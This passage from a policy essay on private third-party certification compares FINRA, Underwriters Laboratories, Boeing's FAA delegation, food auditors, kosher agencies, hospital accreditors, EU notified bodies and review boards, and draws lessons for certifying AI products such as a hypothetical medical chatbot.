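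FINRA changed its rules to give the SEC time to review a fast-track expulsion. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025, and in April 2026 District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims, calling it a private body "subordinate to the SEC". Alpine's remaining claim, that it was entitled to a jury, has to go directly to an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Alpine's lawyers plan to appeal.

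FINRA could still face legal trouble because it tries cases without juries. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not impose fines for fraud through in-house judges, because the accused had a right to a jury. In June 2026 another appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a firm owner who had never registered with it, but raised doubts about trying such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026).

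SEC review may also be a weaker safeguard than Howell's ruling implies. One judge in the 2024 case objected that the SEC does not control whom FINRA investigates or prosecutes, according to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*. A lawyer who represents brokers told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because it depends on a record FINRA compiled. His work gives him a reason to criticize the process, but the SEC will have trouble noticing what FINRA missed if it sees only the evidence FINRA chose to collect.

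A federal AI law could run into the same limits. If it let a private certifier force a model off the market at once, the developer could argue, as Alpine did, that the damage would be done before any public agency had reviewed the decision. A law that let the certifier recommend withdrawal but left the order to an agency would be safer in court but slower in an emergency. To shorten the delay, the law could let the agency suspend a model for a few days while it reviewed the certifier's evidence. State AI laws raise a different legal question, because states have their own constitutions and rules about giving power to private bodies.

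## When has private certification kept products safe, and when has it failed?

Private certifiers also check physical products, where a mistake can kill people. The results have been very different in four American cases, which cover electrical goods, aircraft, processed food and kosher food, even though the company seeking approval pays for the inspection in each.

### Underwriters Laboratories

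Fire insurers wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid for fire damage. In 1893 an engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, that work led to the founding of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) a year later. UL began as a bureau of the insurers' national association and grew into a large non-profit that wrote safety standards, tested products against them and supported itself with fees from its clients. More than 14 billion UL marks appeared on new products in 1998, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*.

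The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, helped UL dominate the market. Its rules required or implied that only UL or one rival, Factory Mutual, could certify certain equipment. Other laboratories complained to OSHA that this cost them business. *Lenny and Goliath*, published by In Compliance, quotes OSHA's 1984 admission that it had set up an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly". OSHA already had rules for accrediting other laboratories but had never applied them, partly because of the cost.

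OSHA promised in a settlement to issue a new rule by March 1984 but did not publish it until April 1988. OSHA's *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (1988) deleted the two laboratories' names from 23 provisions and set out how any laboratory could qualify. UL received only temporary recognition and had to apply for renewal after five years (OSHA, 1995). A manufacturer can now choose and pay any laboratory that OSHA recognises for its type of product, much as AI companies would choose among IVOs under Fathom's proposal.

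In 2012 UL, a non-profit, moved its commercial testing into a for-profit subsidiary. Owners who expect a profit give a laboratory another reason to please its customers, although UL had already depended on customers' fees before the change.

The number of fires the UL mark has prevented is hard to estimate. UL Research Institutes' history notes that the 1893 fair had no major electrical fire, but there was no uninspected fair to compare it with. The number of marks shows how widely manufacturers use them, not how safe the products are. A better test would compare fires caused by marked and unmarked appliances of the same type and age. Even that could overstate the mark's effect, because careful manufacturers may be more likely to seek it.

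There are still good reasons to expect electrical testing to work. A laboratory can overload a hundred identical toasters and see which ones catch fire, and a rival laboratory can repeat the test. If a certified toaster causes a kitchen fire, investigators can often trace the fire to it.

### Boeing employees who certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an airliner, the factory that builds it and each finished plane. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) traces this practice to the 1920s. Under the current scheme, which dates from 2005, Boeing runs a unit of employees who test, inspect and approve its aircraft as representatives of the FAA. The FAA can overrule them or withdraw their authority at any time. Legally, they act independently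 of Boeing, but Boeing pays their salaries.

Delegation lets a small agency oversee a large industry. In 2021 the FAA's certification service had about 1,350 staff for about 1,600 manufacturers, and the Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing had about 40. The FAA argues that company employees can handle routine tasks while its own staff concentrate on new or safety-critical technology. On the 737 MAX, FAA staff missed the danger in a piece of software that was both new and safety-critical.

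Boeing added this software, known as MCAS, because the plane's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions. MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

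*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did not require Boeing to report it.

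In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed to the plan. Another asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could trigger MCAS, but Boeing kept the design. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version. Hours later, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

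Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives later that year. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's staff called this regulatory capture. The test result fits that description poorly, since Boeing hid it from the FAA, much as KPMG deceived the PCAOB. The report has better evidence of capture in cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787.

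In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still seriously misunderstood the MCAS software. Elias recounts that the FAA first received a full explanation of it in January 2019, almost three months after the first crash.

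After the Lion Air crash, the FAA predicted 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its acceptable limit, and around 15 crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. It decided that new instructions to pilots would control the risk until July 2019 and let the planes keep flying. The second crash came that March. Boeing's employees had failed to give the FAA information, but the agency also made its own error of judgement.

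Even after the crashes, a committee of experts appointed by the transport secretary called delegation an appropriate and effective tool, and thought that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer. But it said that employees who represent the FAA should be completely independent in that role.

### Reform, another accident and the return of authority

In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. Managers at airliner manufacturers may no longer threaten the employees who represent the FAA or give them work that interferes with certification. The FAA must approve each representative, and it must check the assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates a safety assessment. A manufacturer that withholds safety-critical information faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for Boeing.

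The law also requires FAA advisers for the largest manufacturers' units and an audit of every unit at least once every seven years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020). Seven years is a long gap, about as long as the time from Boeing's first design of MCAS in 2012 to the second of the two crashes in early 2019. The FAA must also inspect delegated work between audits.

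In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The plane was carrying 177 people, eight of whom suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. Factory workers had removed the panel's bolts for repairs, and Boeing had not made sure they were put back. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), from the federal accident investigators, blames Boeing's training and supervision. It also faults the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with its process for removing parts.

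The FAA, not Boeing's delegates, had issued this plane's airworthiness certificate, as it had for every new 737 MAX since 2019, so a government check at the end of production had also failed to catch the missing bolts.

The FAA limited 737 MAX production after the accident and later began to return the final check to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Their inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, so the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models again from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the monthly limit on 737 MAX production had risen from 38 planes to 47.

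The alternating weeks were a useful trial, but weaker than the back-checks in Gujarat, because the two sides inspected different planes and the factory knew whose week it was. The trial also tested production rather than design. A plane with MCAS could match its approved design and still be dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about whether Boeing's employees would now report a similar design flaw.

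The FAA still decides other matters. OPB's *FAA clears the way* (2026) reports that the agency approved the larger 737 MAX 10 in October 2026 after thousands of hours of test flights. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that in November a new 737 production line had cleared one regulatory hurdle but still needed an FAA audit before it could deliver planes.

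### A "superior" peanut plant

Peanut Corporation of America supplied peanut products to other food companies. In March 2008 AIB International, an auditing firm the company had hired, rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior," with 910 points out of 1,000. A second auditor gave the plant 91 out of 100 a month later, according to Food Engineering. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that salmonella from the company's products then made at least 691 people ill. Officials blamed the outbreak for at least nine deaths, according to 6abc.

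Food Engineering, relying on information from AIB, reported that seven tests at the company had found salmonella in early 2008. The company tested again, got negative results and shipped the product. Larkfield could use the same trick by taking a faulty chatbot to several certifiers and showing only the passing result. Repeated testing works especially well as a trick with food, because bacteria can be in one jar and absent from the next.

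The chief executive of Kellogg, a cereal maker that bought from the peanut company, told Congress that Kellogg had relied on AIB's audits, Supermarket News reports. A Kellogg spokeswoman told Perishable Pundit that Kellogg expected the auditor to review the plant's own test results. The peanut company also sent Kellogg results that showed no salmonella, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the peanut company had released products that had tested positive (CIDRAP News' *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak* (2009)). Private inspectors and laboratories had no duty to report problems to the government (Restaurant Business' *Just how reliable are third party inspections*).

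Nestlé's own inspectors found Peanut Corporation of America's Blakely plant filthy in 2002 and found serious pest problems at its Texas plant in 2006. Nestlé refused to buy from either. AIB rated both plants superior in 2008. The plants could have improved in between, which weakens the comparison, but inspectors found salmonella at the Texas plant in 2009. The gap between Nestlé's findings and AIB's ratings also fits the finding by Short and colleagues that auditors report fewer violations when the supplier pays.

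*Congress Slams Third-party Food Facility Audits* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that an auditor rated Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, "superior" two months before a listeria outbreak that killed 30 people. The farm had scored 95 per cent the year before despite several major and minor deficiencies, according to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*. The FDA suspected the washing equipment and the lack of chlorine in the water, both of which an auditor could have seen. Congressional investigators concluded that the auditors either did not know the FDA's guidance or ignored it. The FDA did not regulate these auditors at the time.

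### Why do kosher certificates work?

Manufacturers also choose and pay the agencies that certify kosher food, but the legal scholar Timothy Lytton regards the system as a success. His *Kosher* (2013) describes more than 300 private certifiers, and The Forward's *In Kosher, We Trust?* names five large agencies that dominate the market. Lytton's *History of the Kosher Food Industry* reports that more than 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher.

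His explanation starts with the buyers, about 8 per cent of whom are religiously observant, look for mistakes and pass on warnings (The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?*, 2013). If both figures describe the same market, that makes nearly a million unpaid inspectors. Each agency prints its symbol on the packet, so buyers know which one to blame. Agencies also have reasons to check one another, because a biscuit certified by one may contain a flavouring certified by another, and a scandal at one could make buyers doubt the rest.

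The history of the kosher trade suggests that buyers who care are not enough to make certification reliable. Observant Jews cared as much about whether their meat was kosher at the start of the twentieth century as they do now, yet the American kosher meat business was then notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and even murder. Lytton credits the later improvement to independent agencies with common standards, trained inspectors and internal checks. This history supports his point about institutions more than his point about buyers.

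Buyers' trust does not prove that the certificates are accurate either. Nobody can taste whether a flavouring came from a forbidden animal, and some mistakes may never be discovered. Picking certified products at random and tracing every ingredient to its source would be a better test.

Lytton thinks kosher certification could help reform food safety audits, and *Private Third-Party Verification of Product Claims* (Lytton 2023) develops it into a general model for qualities that buyers cannot see. But nobody eating a peanut cracker knew that AIB had inspected the peanuts, so they could not have avoided AIB's clients. Printing the auditor's name on the packet would help only if shoppers learned which auditors were good. Kosher buyers can learn this from rabbis, neighbours and agency alerts, but most people who buy crackers have no comparable sources.

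### Why similar arrangements had different results

| | UL | Boeing | Peanut Corporation | Kosher food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Mostly UL, for its own mark | FAA | Food buyers and auditing firms | Agencies, based on Jewish law |
| Who selects the certifier | The manufacturer | Boeing proposes employees; FAA must now approve them | The peanut company | The manufacturer |
| Who pays | The manufacturer | Boeing | The peanut company | The manufacturer |
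| Who checks the certifier | OSHA, for workplace equipment | FAA | No government agency | Other agencies and observant buyers |
| Who is liable for errors | Left largely to the courts; UL can lose OSHA's recognition | Boeing, which also risks fines for withholding information | Left largely to the courts | Left largely to the courts; an agency also risks its reputation |

Who selects the certifier and who pays it cannot explain the different results, because both are nearly the same in every column. The Gujarat experiment still gives good reason to worry about companies paying their certifiers, but other conditions seem to affect how much harm this does.

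Four well-known cases cannot show how often certification fails, because Congress investigates an audit after people die, while plants that deserved their "superior" rating rarely draw attention. A low failure rate can also mean many failures. If only one in a million UL marks had been undeserved in 1998, that would still have been 14,000 marks. The cases can suggest what makes failure more likely, but four are too few to be sure.

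Certification seems to work better when people can spot mistakes early and trace them. A fault in a toaster usually shows up in a laboratory or in one kitchen. Contaminated peanut paste went into many brands of food before anyone traced it to Blakely. Boeing's mistake became plain only after two planes had crashed. Larkfield's missed emergencies would be harder to notice than any of these, because a patient who dies at home may never have told anyone that they asked a chatbot.

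A standard also has to keep up with the product. Kosher rules change slowly, and a toaster stays the same after the test. But Boeing made MCAS more powerful late in the certification process, while some FAA officials still had the earlier version in mind. An AI company can change its model far more often than Boeing changes a plane, so a certificate should name the version tested and lapse when the company changes it significantly.

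Buyers can make up for weak public oversight if they care whether a product meets the standard and can find out. Observant kosher buyers do both. Kellogg had good reason to avoid contaminated peanuts, but it relied on a rating and the supplier's own tests, while Nestlé inspected the supplier's plant. A hospital that recommends Larkfield's chatbot could likewise run its own test, but the patients could not.

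When buyers cannot check a product's safety, a public authority must be able to repeat the technical work. The FAA had the legal power to do this for MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, but it lacked the test results and a full description of the software. An AI supervisor would need access to the certified model, all the developer's test results, including failures, and engineers who could rerun the tests. It would also have to be willing to stop a product based on its own findings, which the FAA was not after the first 737 MAX crash.

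## What has third-party oversight achieved in medicine?

The effect of outside inspectors should be easier to measure in medicine than in aviation, because hospitals treat millions of people and record how many die. Private accreditors inspect most American hospitals, notified bodies certify medical devices in the EU, and ethics boards approve research on human subjects in the United States. All three have operated for decades, but only hospital accreditation has much evidence about its effect on patients, and that effect looks small.

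### How private approval replaces a Medicare inspection

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety rules. A hospital can prove this through an inspection by a state agency, or it can hire a private accreditor that Medicare has approved. If the accreditor passes the hospital, Medicare treats it as having met the rules. In fiscal 2015, 89 per cent of hospitals, about 3,500, used a private accreditor.

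The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, a non-profit that associations of doctors and hospitals founded in 1951. Congress wrote the Joint Commission's role into the original Medicare law of 1965, so for decades it did not have to apply for approval as its rivals did. A 2008 law ended that exemption, much as OSHA had ended the privileged position of Underwriters Laboratories. Hospitals still choose their accreditor and pay its fee. The Joint Commission's inspectors arrive unannounced, usually about every three years.

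### How often do accreditors miss serious problems?

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has long checked the work of hospital accreditors. State inspectors revisit a sample of hospitals, normally within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, and look for serious violations that the accreditor did not report. CMS calls the share of revisited hospitals with such violations the disparity rate. The rate was roughly 40 per cent in the mid-2010s. It fell by 5 per cent in fiscal 2019, according to Health Facilities Management.

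The disparity rate can make accreditors look better than they are, because it divides the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed serious problems by all the hospitals revisited, including those without any. Suppose state inspectors revisit 100 hospitals and find serious problems at 50, of which the accreditor had reported only ten. The disparity rate is 40 per cent, but the accreditor missed problems at 40 of the 50 hospitals that had them, or 80 per cent.

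The state inspectors could also be wrong, or a hospital could have changed between the Joint Commission's visit and theirs. In the late 1990s, the HHS Office of Inspector General, which audits the federal health department, noted that the Joint Commission and the state inspectors had applied different standards. It also found that Medicare's managers rarely watched state inspectors at work and never repeated their inspections, so nobody could say how much of the disagreement was the Joint Commission's fault. The managers' feedback to the Joint Commission was "more deferential than directive".

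Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress* describes the problems accreditors miss, which are concentrated in the physical environment, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. A faulty fire door is dangerous in a fire but will rarely affect a hospital's death rate. An accreditor could therefore do badly on follow-up checks of its inspections with no visible effect on patients.

CMS has also tried sending observers along with the accreditor's inspectors to score their work. The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the aim was to spare hospitals a second inspection. Observers and inspectors also see the same hospital on the same day, which removes one of the inspector general's objections. CMS made 30 of these observations in fiscal 2019 before pausing the pilot. The agency's predecessor had made 20 in 1996 and 1997. In fiscal 2020, CMS also suspended the ordinary back-checks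 because of the pandemic.

An inspector who knows that a federal official is watching will probably be more careful than usual. Observation can therefore show that an accreditor is able to inspect well, but an unannounced repeat visit is a better way to learn how well it usually inspects. Auditors in Gujarat became more accurate after a back-check, so a supervisor that only observes openly also loses some of the deterrent effect of repeat checks.

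### Do accredited hospitals have better results?

The largest American comparison, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, BMJ, 2018), covered about 4,400 hospitals. Roughly three-quarters were accredited, and state agencies inspected the rest. The data included more than four million Medicare patients who had one of 15 common medical conditions or one of six kinds of surgery.

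| | Privately accredited | Inspected by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings passed the paper's threshold for statistical significance, and one favored accredited hospitals while the other favored unaccredited ones. The difference in deaths among medical patients narrowly missed the threshold. If that difference were real and accreditation had caused it, it would mean a worthwhile reduction of four deaths per 1,000 patients. But accredited hospitals also tend to be larger and more urban, and the statistical adjustments may not have fully accounted for these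 differences. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

The results suggest that private inspectors do about as well as government ones. They cannot show whether either kind keeps patients safer than no inspection would, because every hospital in the study had an inspector of some kind. Still, a government short of inspectors could hand routine visits over to private accreditors without an obvious loss of safety, as long as it kept checking the accreditors.

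The Joint Commission's own research is more favourable. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared how often hospitals gave recommended treatments for common diseases in 2004 and 2008. Accredited hospitals were already ahead of unaccredited ones in 2004 and improved more over the next four years. By 2008 they were more likely to score above 90 per cent on 13 of the 16 measures. Most of the researchers worked for the Joint Commission, and the measures recorded what staff did rather than whether patients recovered. The early lead also suggests that better hospitals may have been more likely to seek accreditation.

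Research from other countries is mixed but leans towards a benefit. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported no effect, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. Most of the favourable results on deaths came from two schemes, the Joint Commission's and Denmark's. Some of those results came from comparing hospitals that complied well with hospitals that complied badly, which tests the effect of meeting the standards more than the effect of being inspected.

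*Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* found that heart attack patients were somewhat less likely to die within 30 days at accredited hospitals, but no less likely to be readmitted. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* found no significant overall improvement from accreditation, and a possible rise in deaths in hospital. The paper considers whether accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients, but this explanation fits less well with the rise in heart attack deaths, because heart attacks are severe at any hospital.

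Patients seem to fare about equally well under rival hospital accreditors. A 2026 study, *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, compared hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by DNV Healthcare. The Joint Commission's hospitals had fewer deaths from heart failure, but most other measures showed no significant difference. Competition between the two has not produced an obviously lax or obviously better accreditor.

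### The PIP breast implants

A manufacturer that needs a notified body's certificate for a high-risk device can choose any body designated for that type of device, in any member state, and the manufacturer pays the fee. The certificate is valid throughout the EU.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing firm. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

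According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland was responsible for auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the implant's design and monitoring the implant after it went on sale. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They did not test the finished implants or review the company's business records. PIP's founder later admitted that he had told staff to hide the industrial silicone from the inspectors.

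Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud (Taylor Wessing, 2017). If a factory makes far more implants than its purchases of medical-grade gel allow, it must be using something else. An accountant could have checked this in an afternoon, unless PIP had also forged the invoices.

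A laboratory test would have been harder to evade if TÜV Rheinland had bought the implants from a clinic, because PIP could have prepared clean samples for a visitor. An AI certifier has the same reason to test the chatbot that patients use, since Larkfield could give the certifier a careful version of the model and serve the public a cheaper one.

### What the courts decided about TÜV Rheinland

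Schmitt lost twice in Germany before the country's highest civil court asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling on EU law. In February 2017, the European Court of Justice (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that a notified body did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply.

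This second duty is weaker than it sounds, because a certifier that never checks the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would require it to check them.

The court also confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use a device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, in *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*). The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year.

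French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV Rheinland's liability. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held it liable whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, in a case brought by six distributors and 1,700 women. France's highest court quashed the appeal judgment in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. More than a decade after the fraud came to light, the certifier was liable to some patients but not to others, although it had inspected the same factory under the same EU directive.

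### Two fake implants

PIP lied to its certifier, so its case doesn't show how well notified bodies judged bad products that were described honestly. Journalists tested this. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of an artificial hip whose documents described dangers like those of hips already withdrawn from sale. A Slovak notified body was willing to approve it. A few years later, the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten put together a file for a pelvic mesh that was really a net for mandarin oranges. Several notified bodies replied encouragingly.

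Neither product received a certificate or reached a patient, and a certifier might have noticed the problem later in the process. The reporters were also looking for weak certifiers, so their results do not show how common these were. But a manufacturer with a bad product needed only one weak certifier, because a Slovak certificate also allowed it to sell in Germany and France.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

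In 2017 the EU replaced its device rules with the Medical Devices Regulation. Manufacturers now need stronger clinical evidence, and notified bodies have to make unannounced visits and face closer supervision. Notified bodies also had to apply for designation again. There were about 80 of them before the PIP scandal, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021.

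Some of this fall was intended, since a weak certifier that fails to qualify can no longer approve a product like the orange net. Some of it was due to a backlog of certifiers awaiting approval. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes reduced capacity to a slow, fragmented designation process. Even devices that had been on sale for years needed new certificates under the stricter rules, so demand for inspections grew while the number of certifiers fell.

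The EU kept hospitals supplied by repeatedly postponing the deadline for older devices, which now falls at the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. As a result, the tougher law at first left many devices on the market under certificates issued under the old one. By December 2025 the number of notified bodies had recovered to 51 for medical devices and 19 for diagnostic tests. Citeline's *European Parliament Proposes Radical Changes For The Recertification Of Medical Devices* reports fears of another surge around the new deadlines, when older devices and expiring certificates will need attention at the same time.

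The Commission's own evaluation found that the regulations were making devices safer and the system more transparent, but often at disproportionate cost. Some innovative and niche devices became harder to get, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) also describes delays in patients' access to devices. Strict rules therefore harm patients who miss out on a device's benefits, as well as the companies that bear the costs.

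In December 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the rules. Certificates would no longer be limited to five years, and notified bodies would review devices periodically instead. They would check low- and medium-risk devices less, and some software would move to a lower risk class. The Commission expects savings of more than €3 billion a year. It judged a formal impact assessment unnecessary, so the proposal does not estimate the faults that lighter checks might miss.

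Companies and business associations supplied 260 of the 427 valid responses to the Commission's call for evidence, and consumer organisations supplied one. The imbalance falls well short of capture on Carpenter and Moss's test, because the shortage was real and several national governments and the European Parliament had also asked for changes. But it does show that the Commission heard industry's complaints most often. A manufacturer that knows exactly what a late certificate costs is better placed to give evidence than a patient, who has no way of knowing which inspection prevented an injury.

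The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) supports the proposal's direction and argues that open-ended certificates would maintain safety. National governments broadly agree with the aims, but several worry about the combined effect of so many simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Several also fear that lower fees for small manufacturers would threaten the finances of notified bodies, some of which are small businesses themselves.

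On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee approved the Commission's proposal largely unchanged, as RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German certifiers, warned the same day that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell those checks, so its warning deserves the same caution as MedTech Europe's reassurance. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027.

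### Ethics boards and a fictitious study

In the United States, most research on human subjects needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB). Congress began to require these boards in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. A board reads the research plan and asks whether the risks are acceptable and whether the researchers will properly explain them to volunteers. Most boards belong to universities. Others are independent, often commercial, and charge for their reviews.

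In 2007 a congressional committee began investigating IRBs after learning that one of them, Copernicus IRB, had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud, according to BioWorld. The committee later asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to test the system undercover, partly to find out whether researchers looked for boards that were quick and cheap. GAO investigators invented a company, a doctor and a surgical product called Adhesiabloc, modelled on a real product that had been withdrawn from the market (The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*). They sent three independent boards a study plan that deliberately included features considered signs of significant risk under federal guidance.

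In a federal sting, two of three review boards rejected a fake study plan. One reviewer called it "junk" and another called it the riskiest thing they had seen on the board, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The third board, Coast IRB, approved it. Coast complained that the application was fraudulent and stressed that it had reported the fraud once it discovered it, according to Applied Clinical Trials. But the fraud does not explain the approval, because the plan Coast read contained the dangers that the other two boards had noticed. Coast stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed.

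Three boards are far too few to estimate how many would have approved the study, and two of the three correctly rejected it. The test is better evidence that a company can shop among boards for approval, since this one got a dangerous plan approved even though two boards refused it.

GAO also registered a fictitious board with the federal health department. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the department said that it did not check whether registrations were true, lacked the staff to do so and did not think it worthwhile. The department has since added a notice to its website that registration does not indicate competence. Registration without checks may be worse than none if patients or researchers mistake it for approval.

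### Commercial boards and rare inspections

The same 2023 GAO report found that independent boards reviewed 25 per cent of research on experimental drugs in 2012 and 48 per cent in 2021. The number of independent boards fell over those years, partly because private equity investors merged them. The senators who requested the report, including Elizabeth Warren, warned that private equity had worsened conflicts of interest (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023)). Commercial boards have a reason to please the companies that pay them, and universities that hope to win grants from a study also have a reason to approve it. GAO did not establish that either commercial or university boards protect volunteers better.

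Mergers between review boards leave researchers fewer places to shop for approval. They also make it harder to close a bad board, since thousands of volunteers could be in trials it supervises. Federal policy has concentrated review too. Since 2020, it has required most federally supported studies that span several American institutions to use a single board, where previously each institution might have used its own. This saves months of duplicate review, but if that board misses a danger, there may be no other board to notice it.

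About 2,300 research review boards operate in the United States. The health department's Office for Human Research Protections aims to conduct three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021. If inspectors visited the boards in turn, the FDA would reach each one about once in 17 years, and the health department's office once in more than 500. In practice, they concentrate on boards with more research to review, so large boards are inspected more often than this and small ones less often.

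Inspectors only check whether a board followed the regulations, so more inspections would not show whether the boards work. A board could keep perfect minutes and still approve a plan like Adhesiabloc's. GAO found that neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because there was no agreed way to measure this. The health department accepted GAO's recommendation to look for a measure, and its advisory committee discussed the problem at length in March 2023, according to the research ethics association PRIM&R (2023).

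GAO's fake study already provides a way to measure boards, because investigators knew the right answer and could judge the boards against it. A regulator could send each large board a dangerous plan every year or two and publish which boards approved it. Boards would learn to watch for fakes, but the public wants them to examine every plan that carefully anyway.

### How strict should a certifier be?

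The shortage of notified bodies shows that slow inspections, like careless ones, can hurt patients. Suppose 20 companies each submit a medical chatbot like Larkfield's, and two of the chatbots are dangerous. A certifier could read the companies' own test reports and pass all 20 at once, or it could run its own tests, which would stop the two dangerous chatbots but delay the other 18 by six months.

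If each good chatbot saves two lives a month by sending people to hospital sooner, the delay costs

18 × 2 × 6 = 216 lives

If each dangerous chatbot kills five people a month and stays on sale for a year before anyone notices, reading the reports costs

2 × 5 × 12 = 120 lives

On these invented figures, the quick review is better. If each dangerous chatbot causes ten deaths a month, the quick review leads to 240 deaths instead of 120, and the thorough tests become worthwhile. The choice depends on how many products are dangerous, how much harm they do and how long the harm goes unnoticed. Neither the EU's proposal to relax its device rules nor GAO's review of ethics boards includes figures for all three.

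The third figure is the easiest to change. If hospitals reported chatbot failures promptly and a dangerous product came off the market within three months instead of twelve, even the chatbots that kill ten people a month would kill 60 people in total rather than 240. Good monitoring after sale can make a lighter inspection before sale acceptable, but the monitoring has to be in place first. Otherwise, inspection would be relaxed while failures were still going unnoticed.

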